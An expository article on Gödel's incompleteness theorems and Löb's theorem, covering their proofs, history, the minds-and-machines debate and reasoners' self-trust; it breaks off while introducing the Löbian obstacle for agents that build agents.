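# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem as limits on self-knowledge

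## Formal proof, self-reference and the first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem are results in mathematical logic about what a system of reasoning can prove about itself. Kurt Gödel published his two theorems in 1931, and Martin Löb published his in 1955. They bear on the old philosophical question of whether a reasoner can establish, by its own reasoning, that its reasoning is reliable.

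The question is hard to make precise for a person, because nobody has a complete list of the steps a person is willing to take in an argument. Logicians therefore study formal systems, also called theories. A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all specified so exactly that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. The specification determines what the system can and cannot prove, so logicians can prove theorems about the system's reliability.

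In the 1920s David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, wanted to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove that its axioms led to no contradiction, using only elementary ("finitary") reasoning about strings of symbols. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of the mathematics of the infinite, and such a proof would have answered them without relying on the methods they rejected. According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, Gödel set out to contribute to this programme. He was looking for a consistency proof when he found his first theorem, apparently in the summer of 1930.

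The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. ("First-order" means its variables range only over numbers, not over sets of numbers.) A few axioms give the basic laws of adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula of its language, but a machine can routinely check whether a given formula is one of them.

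The notation T ⊢ φ, read as "T proves φ", means only that a proof of φ from T's axioms exists. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true. The converse fails, as an example below shows.

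Truth and provability are different properties. Whether the sentence "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true depends on the numbers, while whether PA proves it depends on whether a certain finite string of symbols exists. The first incompleteness theorem shows that no theory whose axioms can be listed by an algorithm proves all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones.

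### Turning proofs into numbers

PA is a theory of numbers, so applying it to its own proofs requires encoding those proofs as numbers. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, uses an especially simple code that assigns each of fifteen basic symbols one digit in base 16. For example, "0" gets the digit b and "=" gets f, so the sentence 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which is 3,067 in decimal. The unused digit 0 separates the lines of a proof, so a whole proof also becomes a single number. The number that encodes a formula or proof is its Gödel number, and ⌜φ⌝ stands for the Gödel number of φ. Gödel's own code used products of prime powers, but the choice of code hardly matters as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

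To check the claim "n encodes a proof of φ", we first decode n. If the result is not a list of formulas, the answer is no. If it is, we check whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and whether the last line is φ. The list is finite and every step is mechanical, so the check always ends with a yes or a no.

PA can carry out this check in the following sense. For any relation between numbers that a computer can decide, there is an arithmetical formula for which PA proves the correct answer in every particular case. In 1953 Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson showed that far less than PA is enough. Robinson arithmetic, a theory with a handful of axioms and no induction, already suffices. This is less surprising than it sounds. As Heck points out, working out a particular sum or remainder never requires an appeal to induction or to any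 other deep principle. So there is a formula Prf(x, y) with two properties:

- if n encodes a proof of φ in T, then T ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝);
- if n does not encode a proof of φ in T, then T ⊢ ¬Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝).

In 1931 Gödel defined the corresponding relation as the last in a chain of 45 definitions. The provability predicate is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". The notation □φ, read "φ is provable in T", is short for that formula applied to ⌜φ⌝.

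The provability predicate is less symmetric than Prf. If T proves φ, then some number encodes the proof, and T can verify this, so T ⊢ □φ. But if T does not prove φ, one would have to check every number, and T is not guaranteed to prove ¬□φ.

### The diagonal lemma

The next step is to construct a sentence about its own Gödel number. The sentence can describe a calculation whose result is that number. It cannot simply contain the number's numeral, because in the usual codes a sentence has a larger number than any number whose numeral it contains.

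The diagonal lemma makes this general. Let T be a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, that is, one blank to fill with a number. Then there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). Such a D is a fixed point of A. The proof, which here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, goes like this:

1. Given the number m of a formula with one blank, and any number n, a machine can write the numeral for n into the blank and compute the Gödel number of the result. Call that number sub(m, n). Because the operation is computable, T has a formula S(x, y, z) that represents "z = sub(x, y)". Nothing prevents n from being m itself, in which case a formula receives its own number.
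2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. In words: "putting x into formula number x gives a formula whose number has property A".
3. B(x) is itself a formula with one blank, so it has a Gödel number, k. Let D be the sentence B(k).
4. D is what results from putting k into formula number k. Its own Gödel number is therefore sub(k, k). This is one particular calculation, and T can carry it out: T ⊢ ∀y[S(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝].
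5. Written out, D is ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(k, k, y)]. By step 4, T proves this equivalent to ∃y[A(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝], which is just a long way of writing A(⌜D⌝). So T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Each step of this proof is easy, but the whole is still hard to grasp. Salehi (2020), in *On the Diagonal Lemma of Gödel and Carnap*, remarks that essentially one proof of the lemma has appeared since 1934, and calls that proof tricky. An example with invented numbers helps. Let A(x) be "x is even". Then B(x) is "putting x into formula number x gives a formula with an even number". If B(x) has the number 712, then D is B(712), or "putting 712 into formula number 712 gives a formula with an even number". Formula 712 is B(x), and putting 712 into it gives B(712), which is D. Suppose that D has the number 90,415. PA can do this calculation too, so it proves that D holds if and only if 90,415 is even. Since 90,415 is odd, PA proves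 that D is false.

There is no paradox here. With a different code, D might have had an even number, and PA would have proved it. Real codes give far larger numbers. Heck repeats a story from the logician George Boolos, who once had a graduate student write out in full a formula for a closely related operation, which took about six pages.

The lemma gives a provable equivalence between two different sentences, D and A(⌜D⌝). This guarantees that they have the same truth value, but not that they have the same meaning. People often say that D "says of itself" that it has property A, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that this description suggests too much.

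Neither Gödel nor the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom textbooks usually credit with the lemma, stated it in its modern form. Gödel's 1931 paper contains only one instance, for the property "not provable". Carnap published a general form in 1934, and Gödel acknowledged it in his Princeton lectures that year. But Carnap's result is about truth, as the logician Peter Smith shows in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, which goes through the early papers one by one. For any A(x), Carnap finds a sentence D that is true exactly when A(⌜D⌝) is true. In the modern lemma, T *proves* this equivalence. Carnap had what he needed to take this small extra step, but he did not take it.

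Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, suggested on a logicians' mailing list that the provable version of Carnap's equivalence might follow from the original by Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, and withdrew the suggestion three days later. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true, but Carnap's equivalence concerns only one interpretation, the natural numbers.

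### The first incompleteness theorem

The quickest way from the lemma to incompleteness is through the undefinability of truth. If arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the Gödel numbers of true sentences, applying the lemma to ¬True(x) would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, so no such formula exists. Tarski published this result in 1933. Provability does have a formula, so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the same, and if T is sound, there are truths that T does not prove. In a letter that Smith quotes, Gödel called the undefinability of truth "the true reason" for undecidable propositions. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, proves that suitable versions of the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem and the first incompleteness theorem are equivalent over a very weak base theory.

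That argument assumes that T is sound, which is a lot to assume about a theory whose reliability is in question. Gödel's official proof gets by with less, and it also produces a specific sentence. Apply the lemma to "x is not provable in T". The result is the Gödel sentence G, for which

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

*If T is consistent, then T does not prove G.* Suppose T did prove G. Then some number n would encode the proof, and T would prove that it does, so T ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) and hence T ⊢ □G. But T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it would prove both G and ¬G and be inconsistent.

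*T does not prove ¬G, provided that T is ω-consistent.* Suppose that T did prove ¬G. By the equivalence, T ⊢ □G, so T proves that some number encodes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, it does not prove G, so no number encodes such a proof. T proves this for each number separately, so T ⊢ ¬Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), T ⊢ ¬Prf(1, ⌜G⌝), and so on. T would then prove that a number with a certain property exists while refuting every particular candidate. Gödel called a theory ω-consistent if it never does this. It is enough here to assume the weaker condition that T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number that passes such-and-such a mechanical check".

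Plain consistency does not cover the second half because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about what is provable. Suppose PA is consistent, and let G be its Gödel sentence. Adding ¬G to PA as a new axiom gives a larger theory that is consistent, since PA does not prove G. The larger theory is also unsound, because it proves that some number encodes a PA-proof of G when none does. It avoids contradiction because its axioms all hold in certain "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. In these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of G".

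In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the stronger assumption by using a different sentence, roughly "for any proof of this sentence there is a smaller-numbered proof of its negation". If T is consistent, it proves neither Rosser's sentence nor its negation.

So every consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic is incomplete. This result is well established, and researchers have checked proofs of it by computer since 1986. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report proofs of both incompleteness theorems in the proof checker Lean. They believe these are the first proofs carried out entirely within arithmetic.

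A theory without enough arithmetic can be complete, as are the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication and first-order Euclidean geometry. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line, but the new theory is also a formal system with enough arithmetic, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem concerns one system at a time. Another system may prove what one leaves open, so the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense.

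Popular accounts describe G as "true but unprovable", but both parts of that description depend on T being consistent. If T is consistent, no number encodes a proof of G, so ¬□G is true, and therefore so is G. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, so G is false. G is therefore true exactly when T is consistent, and anyone who asserts G outright assumes that T is consistent. There may be excellent reasons to assume this for PA, but the proof of the theorem does not provide them. The well-known argument that human beings, unlike machines, can see that G is true relies on the same assumption. The theorem by itself establishes only the conditional "if T is consistent, then G". PA and stronger theories can prove this conditional about themselves, and it follows that, if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency.

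## The second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

To prove "if T is consistent, then G" inside T, we need a sentence of arithmetic for "T is consistent". Let ⊥ be the false equation 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and a consistent theory with some arithmetic never proves ⊥, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥. We therefore write Con(T) for the sentence ¬□⊥, which means "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T).

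"Enough" arithmetic means more here than in the first theorem. Robinson arithmetic can check any particular proof, but the usual argument for the second theorem requires a T that can prove general statements about all of its own proofs. This takes some induction, and PA has more than the argument requires.

### The derivability conditions

The argument uses three facts about the provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

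- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that if "φ implies ψ" and φ are both provable, then so is ψ.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why PA meets these conditions. D1 holds because PA can verify any particular PA-proof, as in the first theorem. D2 holds because PA can prove that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line always gives a proof of ψ. D3 is much harder because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

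D1 and D3 are easy to confuse. D1 applies only when T proves φ. D3 is an implication that T proves for every φ, even one that T can't prove, so we can use it when we have only assumed that φ is provable.

### Why T does not prove Con(T)

The first half of the first theorem showed that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. We now repeat that argument inside T, starting from the fixed point T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G:

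1. T ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥). This is half of the fixed point, with ¬□G written as "□G implies a falsehood".
2. T ⊢ □(G → (□G → ⊥)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □(□G → ⊥), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, which is line 6 turned round.
8. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, by the other half of the fixed point.

If T also proved Con(T), then by line 8 it would prove G. By the first theorem, only an inconsistent T proves G, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

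Gödel only sketched this argument, at the end of his 1931 paper. John von Neumann, who had heard him announce the first theorem in September 1930, found the second independently and wrote to Gödel about it that November. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first detailed proof appeared in 1939, in a textbook by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, which Bernays mainly wrote. Their conditions on the provability predicate were awkward, and the simpler list above goes back to Löb's 1955 paper.

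The converse of line 8 is also a theorem of T. A theory that proves ⊥ proves everything, including G, and T can prove this about itself, so T ⊢ □⊥ → □G. Since T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, taking the contrapositive gives T ⊢ G → Con(T). So G, an artificial-looking sentence about its own Gödel number, is provably equivalent in T to the statement that T is consistent.

The same reasoning works for any sentence in place of G. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, points out that a consistent T proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ. If it did, it could also prove that it does not prove everything, and hence that it is consistent. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove that two plus two is five, but it cannot prove that it does not prove this. The same is true of every other sentence it fails to prove.

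A consistent theory can even prove its own inconsistency. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬G, as we saw. Since G is provably equivalent to Con(PA), PA + ¬G is the same theory as PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself, since it has all of PA's axioms. If PA is consistent, both conclusions are false.

A proof of Con(T) in T would not, on its own, be evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would prove Con(T) too. The second incompleteness theorem matters more because it undermined Hilbert's hope for a finitary consistency proof. For example, mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), then no weaker part of ZFC does either.

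### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

The Gödel sentence is a fixed point of "not provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a fixed point of "provable", a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. The answer is not obvious, because H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither case leads to a contradiction.

Georg Kreisel gave the first published answer in 1953, that it depends on how one expresses provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, reconstruct his examples in a simpler form that Henkin suggested. The first formula holds of a sentence if the sentence is provable or is H₁, where H₁ is chosen so that it applies this formula to its own number. H₁ is then trivially provable. The second formula holds of a sentence if the sentence is provable and is not H₂, where H₂ is chosen in the same way. T then refutes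 H₂. Both formulas hold of exactly the provable sentences, but Henkin objected that neither expresses provability. "Provable or equal to H₁" is a different property from "provable", even if the same sentences have it.

For the standard provability predicate, Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H. The paper derives this from a more general result, now called Löb's theorem:

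If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Since T proves □H → H, it also proves H. Löb originally proved only this special case and credited the general version to an anonymous referee. Many years later, Henkin confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

To prove the theorem, suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), so L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Then:

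1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), from the fixed point.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
8. T ⊢ L, from line 7 and the fixed point.
9. T ⊢ □L, by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines are the earlier proof with φ in place of ⊥. The rest resembles an old trick for proving anything. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is what S states. We supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that *if* S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly S. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

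This is Curry's paradox. Löb's paper includes a version of it, also at the referee's suggestion, and notes that it doesn't use the word "not". Curry's argument moves freely between "S is true" and S. Arithmetic has no formula for truth, so L uses provability instead, and we cannot conclude φ from "φ is provable" without a further assumption. The proof takes that step only at line 7, using the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. Without that assumption, the argument stops at line 6, which shows at most that "Santa Claus exists" is provable.

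The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let U be the theory T + ¬φ. Then U proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. U also proves that T proves φ exactly when U is inconsistent, so U proves Con(U). By the second incompleteness theorem, U is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

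### How much of its own soundness a theory proves

Consistency is a modest virtue, as the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. What we would like to know about a theory is that it is sound. Without a formula for truth, T cannot state this in one sentence. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, the infinite collection of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. Logicians also call it local reflection. (If we read □φ as "the agent believes φ", each of these sentences says that the agent is right about φ if it believes φ.)

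Gödel had already noticed in 1933 that T does not prove the whole schema □φ → φ, since the instance for a false equation gives Con(T). Löb's theorem goes further and shows that T proves an instance only if it already proves φ. Such an instance is of no use, because it follows immediately from φ. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

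The theorem also covers sentences that have nothing to do with proofs or consistency. Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 by a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormously long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, using methods that go beyond PA. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove Goodstein's result. PA does prove it for any particular starting number, because the calculation down to 0 is a proof, though it may be far too long to write out.

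Since PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, Löb's theorem implies that PA also does not prove the sentence "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". Anyone who trusts PA would accept this sentence, and it is trivially true because its "if" part is false. But PA cannot prove that the "if" part is false, because a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA.

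### Stronger theories

A stronger theory can prove every instance of PA's soundness schema. ZFC, for example, has a set of all natural numbers, which we can use to define truth for sentences of arithmetic. This does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the definition is in the language of set theory. ZFC then proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and therefore, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything PA proves is true. So ZFC proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every arithmetical sentence φ, including Goodstein's theorem.

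ZFC's proof that PA is sound settles the question for someone who already trusts ZFC. But ZFC proves everything that PA proves and much more, so anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, let alone its own soundness.

We could instead add the missing consistency statement as an axiom. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the resulting sequence of theories. Let ZFC⁺ be ZFC with Con(ZFC) as a new axiom. ZFC⁺ proves that ZFC is consistent, but not that ZFC⁺ is. Adding Con(ZFC⁺) gives ZFC⁺⁺, which also cannot prove its own consistency. Combining the theories from all the finite stages into one does not help either, because a computer can still recognise its axioms, so the second theorem still applies.

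Each consistency axiom also adds less than the soundness schema does. Let PA⁺ be PA with Con(PA) as an axiom, and suppose that PA⁺ proved every instance of PA's soundness schema. One instance is "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)". Since PA⁺ proves Con(PA), it would also prove that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). That statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA⁺, which by the second theorem PA⁺ cannot prove if it is consistent.

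In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent without using a theory as strong as ZFC. He assumed a form of induction along an infinite ordering much longer than the natural numbers, up to an ordinal called ε₀. Many people who are wary of set theory accept this principle, but it follows from the second theorem that PA does not prove it.

### Which assumptions matter

Some consistent theories do prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed a family of them, each with an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. The diagonal lemma allows us to add such an axiom to PA too, but by the second theorem the result would be inconsistent. Willard's theories stay consistent because they cannot prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. Their basic operations include subtraction and division instead.

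Multiplication matters because the proof of the second theorem repeatedly builds longer texts from shorter ones, as when it joins two proofs for D2. In a code like Heck's, joining two texts gives a number roughly equal to the product of their numbers. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist therefore has no guarantee that the longer text has a Gödel number.

The other assumption is about how we express provability. Using Rosser's idea, we can instead call φ Rosser-provable if some number encodes a proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable and Rosser-provable. Yet PA proves that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable. This is because PA has a proof of ¬⊥, with some Gödel number n, and PA can prove, case by case, that no number up to n encodes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would therefore have a number larger than n,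 so the smaller-numbered proof of ¬⊥ would prevent ⊥ from being Rosser-provable.

This does not contradict the second theorem, because Rosser's predicate satisfies D1 but cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. It shows that two formulas can hold of exactly the same sentences even though PA proves different things about the two formulas. It is disputed whether any such provable sentence should count as a statement of consistency.

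Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, concludes that the second theorem is a collection of theorems, each pairing a version of the consistency statement with conditions that make it unprovable. For Con(T) as defined here, the usual conditions are stronger than necessary. Kurahashi shows that D1 and D3 still suffice when combined with two principles that are jointly weaker than D2. The first is that if T proves φ and ψ equivalent, it also proves □φ and □ψ equivalent. The second is that T proves that if φ and ψ are each provable, so is their conjunction.

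The derivability conditions do not define provability, however. Halbach and Visser note that the formula x = x, which holds of every number, satisfies all three. If we read □ this way, ¬□⊥ is false, and unsurprisingly a consistent PA does not prove it.

### A computer-checked proof

The proofs above are short because they assume the derivability conditions. The Lean project that Saitou and Noguchi reported in September 2026 proves the conditions too. Earlier computer-checked proofs of the second theorem either assumed some necessary facts as axioms, as Russell O'Connor's did, or replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets, as Lawrence Paulson's did.

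Saitou and Noguchi prove the second theorem for every consistent theory that contains IΣ₁ and whose axioms a computer can recognise. IΣ₁ is a weaker version of PA, with induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number that passes a given mechanical check". They also prove Löb's theorem and its formal version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is a theorem of IΣ₁. Finally, they show that the Rosser-style consistency sentence is provable.

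The project also covers Robert Solovay's 1976 theorem about general laws of provability, such as □φ → □□φ. These laws use only letters, □ and connectives like "not" and "if", and PA proves them whatever sentences replace the letters. Solovay showed that they all follow from propositional logic, D1, D2 and the formal version of Löb's theorem. (D3 follows from the others.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that a procedure can decide whether any proposed law is among them.

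Saitou and Noguchi needed to know that PA is consistent to apply their general theorems to it, so they also proved its consistency in Lean. Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, and the second incompleteness theorem applies to it too.

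## The case that no reasoner can fully certify its own reasoning

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about formal systems, and applying them to anyone's reasoning takes a further assumption. In a second letter to Gödel, at the end of November 1930, John von Neumann assumed that mathematicians can write out any finitary argument as a proof in a suitable formal system, such as PA or set theory. A finitary proof that the system is consistent would then be a proof inside the system, which Gödel's second theorem excludes. Von Neumann concluded that classical mathematics has no rigorous justification. Gödel was more cautious at first, and his 1931 paper allowed that some finitary proofs might fall outside any such system.

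The same argument applies to a single person. If one formal system generates everything I would accept as a proof, then no argument I would accept proves that the system is consistent.

### Minds and machines

Some philosophers concluded instead that human reasoning is not a formal system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces this idea from Gödel to the physicist Roger Penrose. The debate concerns only the mathematical output of an idealised mind, one that makes no slips and has no limits of memory. Gödel argued that either no machine can match the output of such a mind, or there are mathematical truths that the mind can never prove. He called this a "mathematically established fact". He also believed the first alternative was true, but did not think he could prove it.

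The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in a 1959 talk and a 1961 article that no machine can produce exactly the sentences of arithmetic that a person can prove, and Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline, the argument starts by assuming that there is such a machine. It corresponds to a formal system T, which has a Gödel sentence G that T does not prove. According to the argument, the person can see that G is true by following Gödel's reasoning. The person can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the assumption.

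The usual reply is that I can see that G is true only if I know that T is consistent. Otherwise, I can conclude only that if T is consistent, then G is true. T proves this too, so I have no advantage over the machine.

Lucas could answer that I do know that T is consistent, because T proves only what I can prove, and I can prove only truths. But then I must know both that my proofs are reliable and that T is the system that generates them. A system that generates all my proofs might be so complicated that if someone showed me its axioms, I might not recognize them as mine, or even know that they were consistent. Gödel acknowledged this gap in a 1972 remark that Aldini (2015) quotes. He allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that we might even discover it empirically, but without being able to prove the equivalence.

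### Knowing one's own program

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt turned this gap into a theorem. He worked in the language of arithmetic with an added symbol K, where Kφ means "I know φ". His theory, epistemic arithmetic, makes these assumptions about the knower:

- It knows every logical truth and every axiom of PA, including induction for formulas that contain K.
- If it knows φ → ψ and knows φ, then it knows ψ.
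- Whatever it knows is true: Kφ → φ.
- If it knows φ, then it knows that it knows φ.
- It knows that the general principles in this list hold.

Now number all computer programs, and let W<sub>e</sub> be the set of numbers that program e eventually prints. For a formula φ(x) with one blank, consider two statements:

- ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W<sub>e</sub>). For some particular program, the knower knows that this program prints exactly the numbers of which it knows φ.
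- K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W<sub>e</sub>). The knower knows that some program does this.

The two differ only in the order of K and ∃e, as knowing who committed a murder differs from knowing that somebody did. Reinhardt showed that the first cannot hold for every φ(x) under the assumptions of epistemic arithmetic. He conjectured that the second can, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. According to *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013), Carlson's proof uses induction up to the ordinal ε₀·ω, somewhat further than Gentzen went to prove PA consistent.

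Reinhardt's half is much easier. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof in a slightly simpler setting, where W<sub>e</sub> contains the Gödel numbers of all the sentences the knower knows. Suppose the knower knows this about program e.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which PA proves D ↔ ⌜D⌝ ∉ W<sub>e</sub>.
2. Since the knower knows exactly what program e prints, D is equivalent to "I do not know D".
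3. Suppose that D is false. Then the knower knows D, and whatever it knows is true, so D is true. This is a contradiction, so D is true.
4. The argument so far used only arithmetic, the fact that e is the knower's program, and one case of "whatever I know is true". The knower knows all of these, and it knows what follows from them. So it knows D.
5. Then program e prints D, so by step 1, D is false.

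Only step 4 requires the knower to *know* that its knowledge is true, and without that assumption the contradiction disappears. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is and knows only truths, but does not know that it knows only truths. So an idealised machine can know that it is reliable or know which program it is, but not both.

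This is a problem for Lucas's argument, which needs both. Koellner formulates the debate in an extension of Reinhardt's theory that adds a notion of truth. Gödel's either-or is provable there, but Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show that "no machine can match the mind" is not. The principles the argument relies on are therefore compatible with our being machines that know they are reliable but do not know their own programs, though this does not show that we are machines.

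The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to an earlier step, the assumption that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. The Knower Paradox suggests that we cannot. Suppose we treat "known" as a property of Gödel numbers, as we did with "provable". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and steps 3 to 5 lead to a contradiction without mentioning programs. Reinhardt's theory avoids the paradox because K attaches to sentences rather than to their numbers, so the lemma does not apply to K. The lemma applies again if the knower knows its own program, because "I know D" is then equivalent to a statement of arithmetic.

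### Reasoners who believe themselves consistent

In 1986 the logician Raymond Smullyan presented the second theorem as a result about belief by reading □φ as "the reasoner believes φ". His stories are set on an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A logician who believes these rules meets a native, who tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If he is a knight, his statement is true, so she will never believe that he is one. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so at some point she will believe that he is a knight. "He is a knight" is therefore equivalent to "I will never believe that he is a knight", just as G is equivalent to ¬□G.

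Suppose the logician also believes she is consistent. She reasons: "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will know that I believe it. But I will also conclude that what he said is true, and so that I do not believe it. That would make me inconsistent. Since I am consistent, I will never believe he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." Because she believed she was consistent, she now believes he is a knight. She therefore believes both that she holds this belief and that she does not, so she has become inconsistent.

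This argument assumes a reasoner who meets the derivability conditions: she believes whatever follows from her beliefs, she believes that she believes something whenever she does, and she believes both of these things about herself. She doesn't have to be a machine, so even if Lucas were right that no program matches the human mind, a mind that met these conditions would have the same problem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses Löb's theorem to criticize the standard logics of belief. One popular system has an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction, and a rule that the agent believes every theorem of the system. The agent therefore believes that it is consistent. If it can also form self-referential sentences about its beliefs, Löb's theorem applies and the agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents has to allow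 such sentences, since people understand them easily.

However, people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and most of us hold beliefs with some doubt. The result also does not force the logician to believe that she is inconsistent, because she can stay consistent by having no opinion on the matter.

### The Löbian obstacle

A reasoner who has no opinion about her own reliability may still have to decide whether to rely on someone who reasons as she does. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for an agent that builds another agent. Suppose that agent A1 acts only when its theory T proves that the action will achieve a certain goal. A1 is considering whether to build A0, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A1 can read A0's program, so it can prove that A0 acts only on proofs. It would like to reason as follows:

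1. If A0 performs an action, then T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that the action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. So if A0 performs an action, the action achieves the goal.

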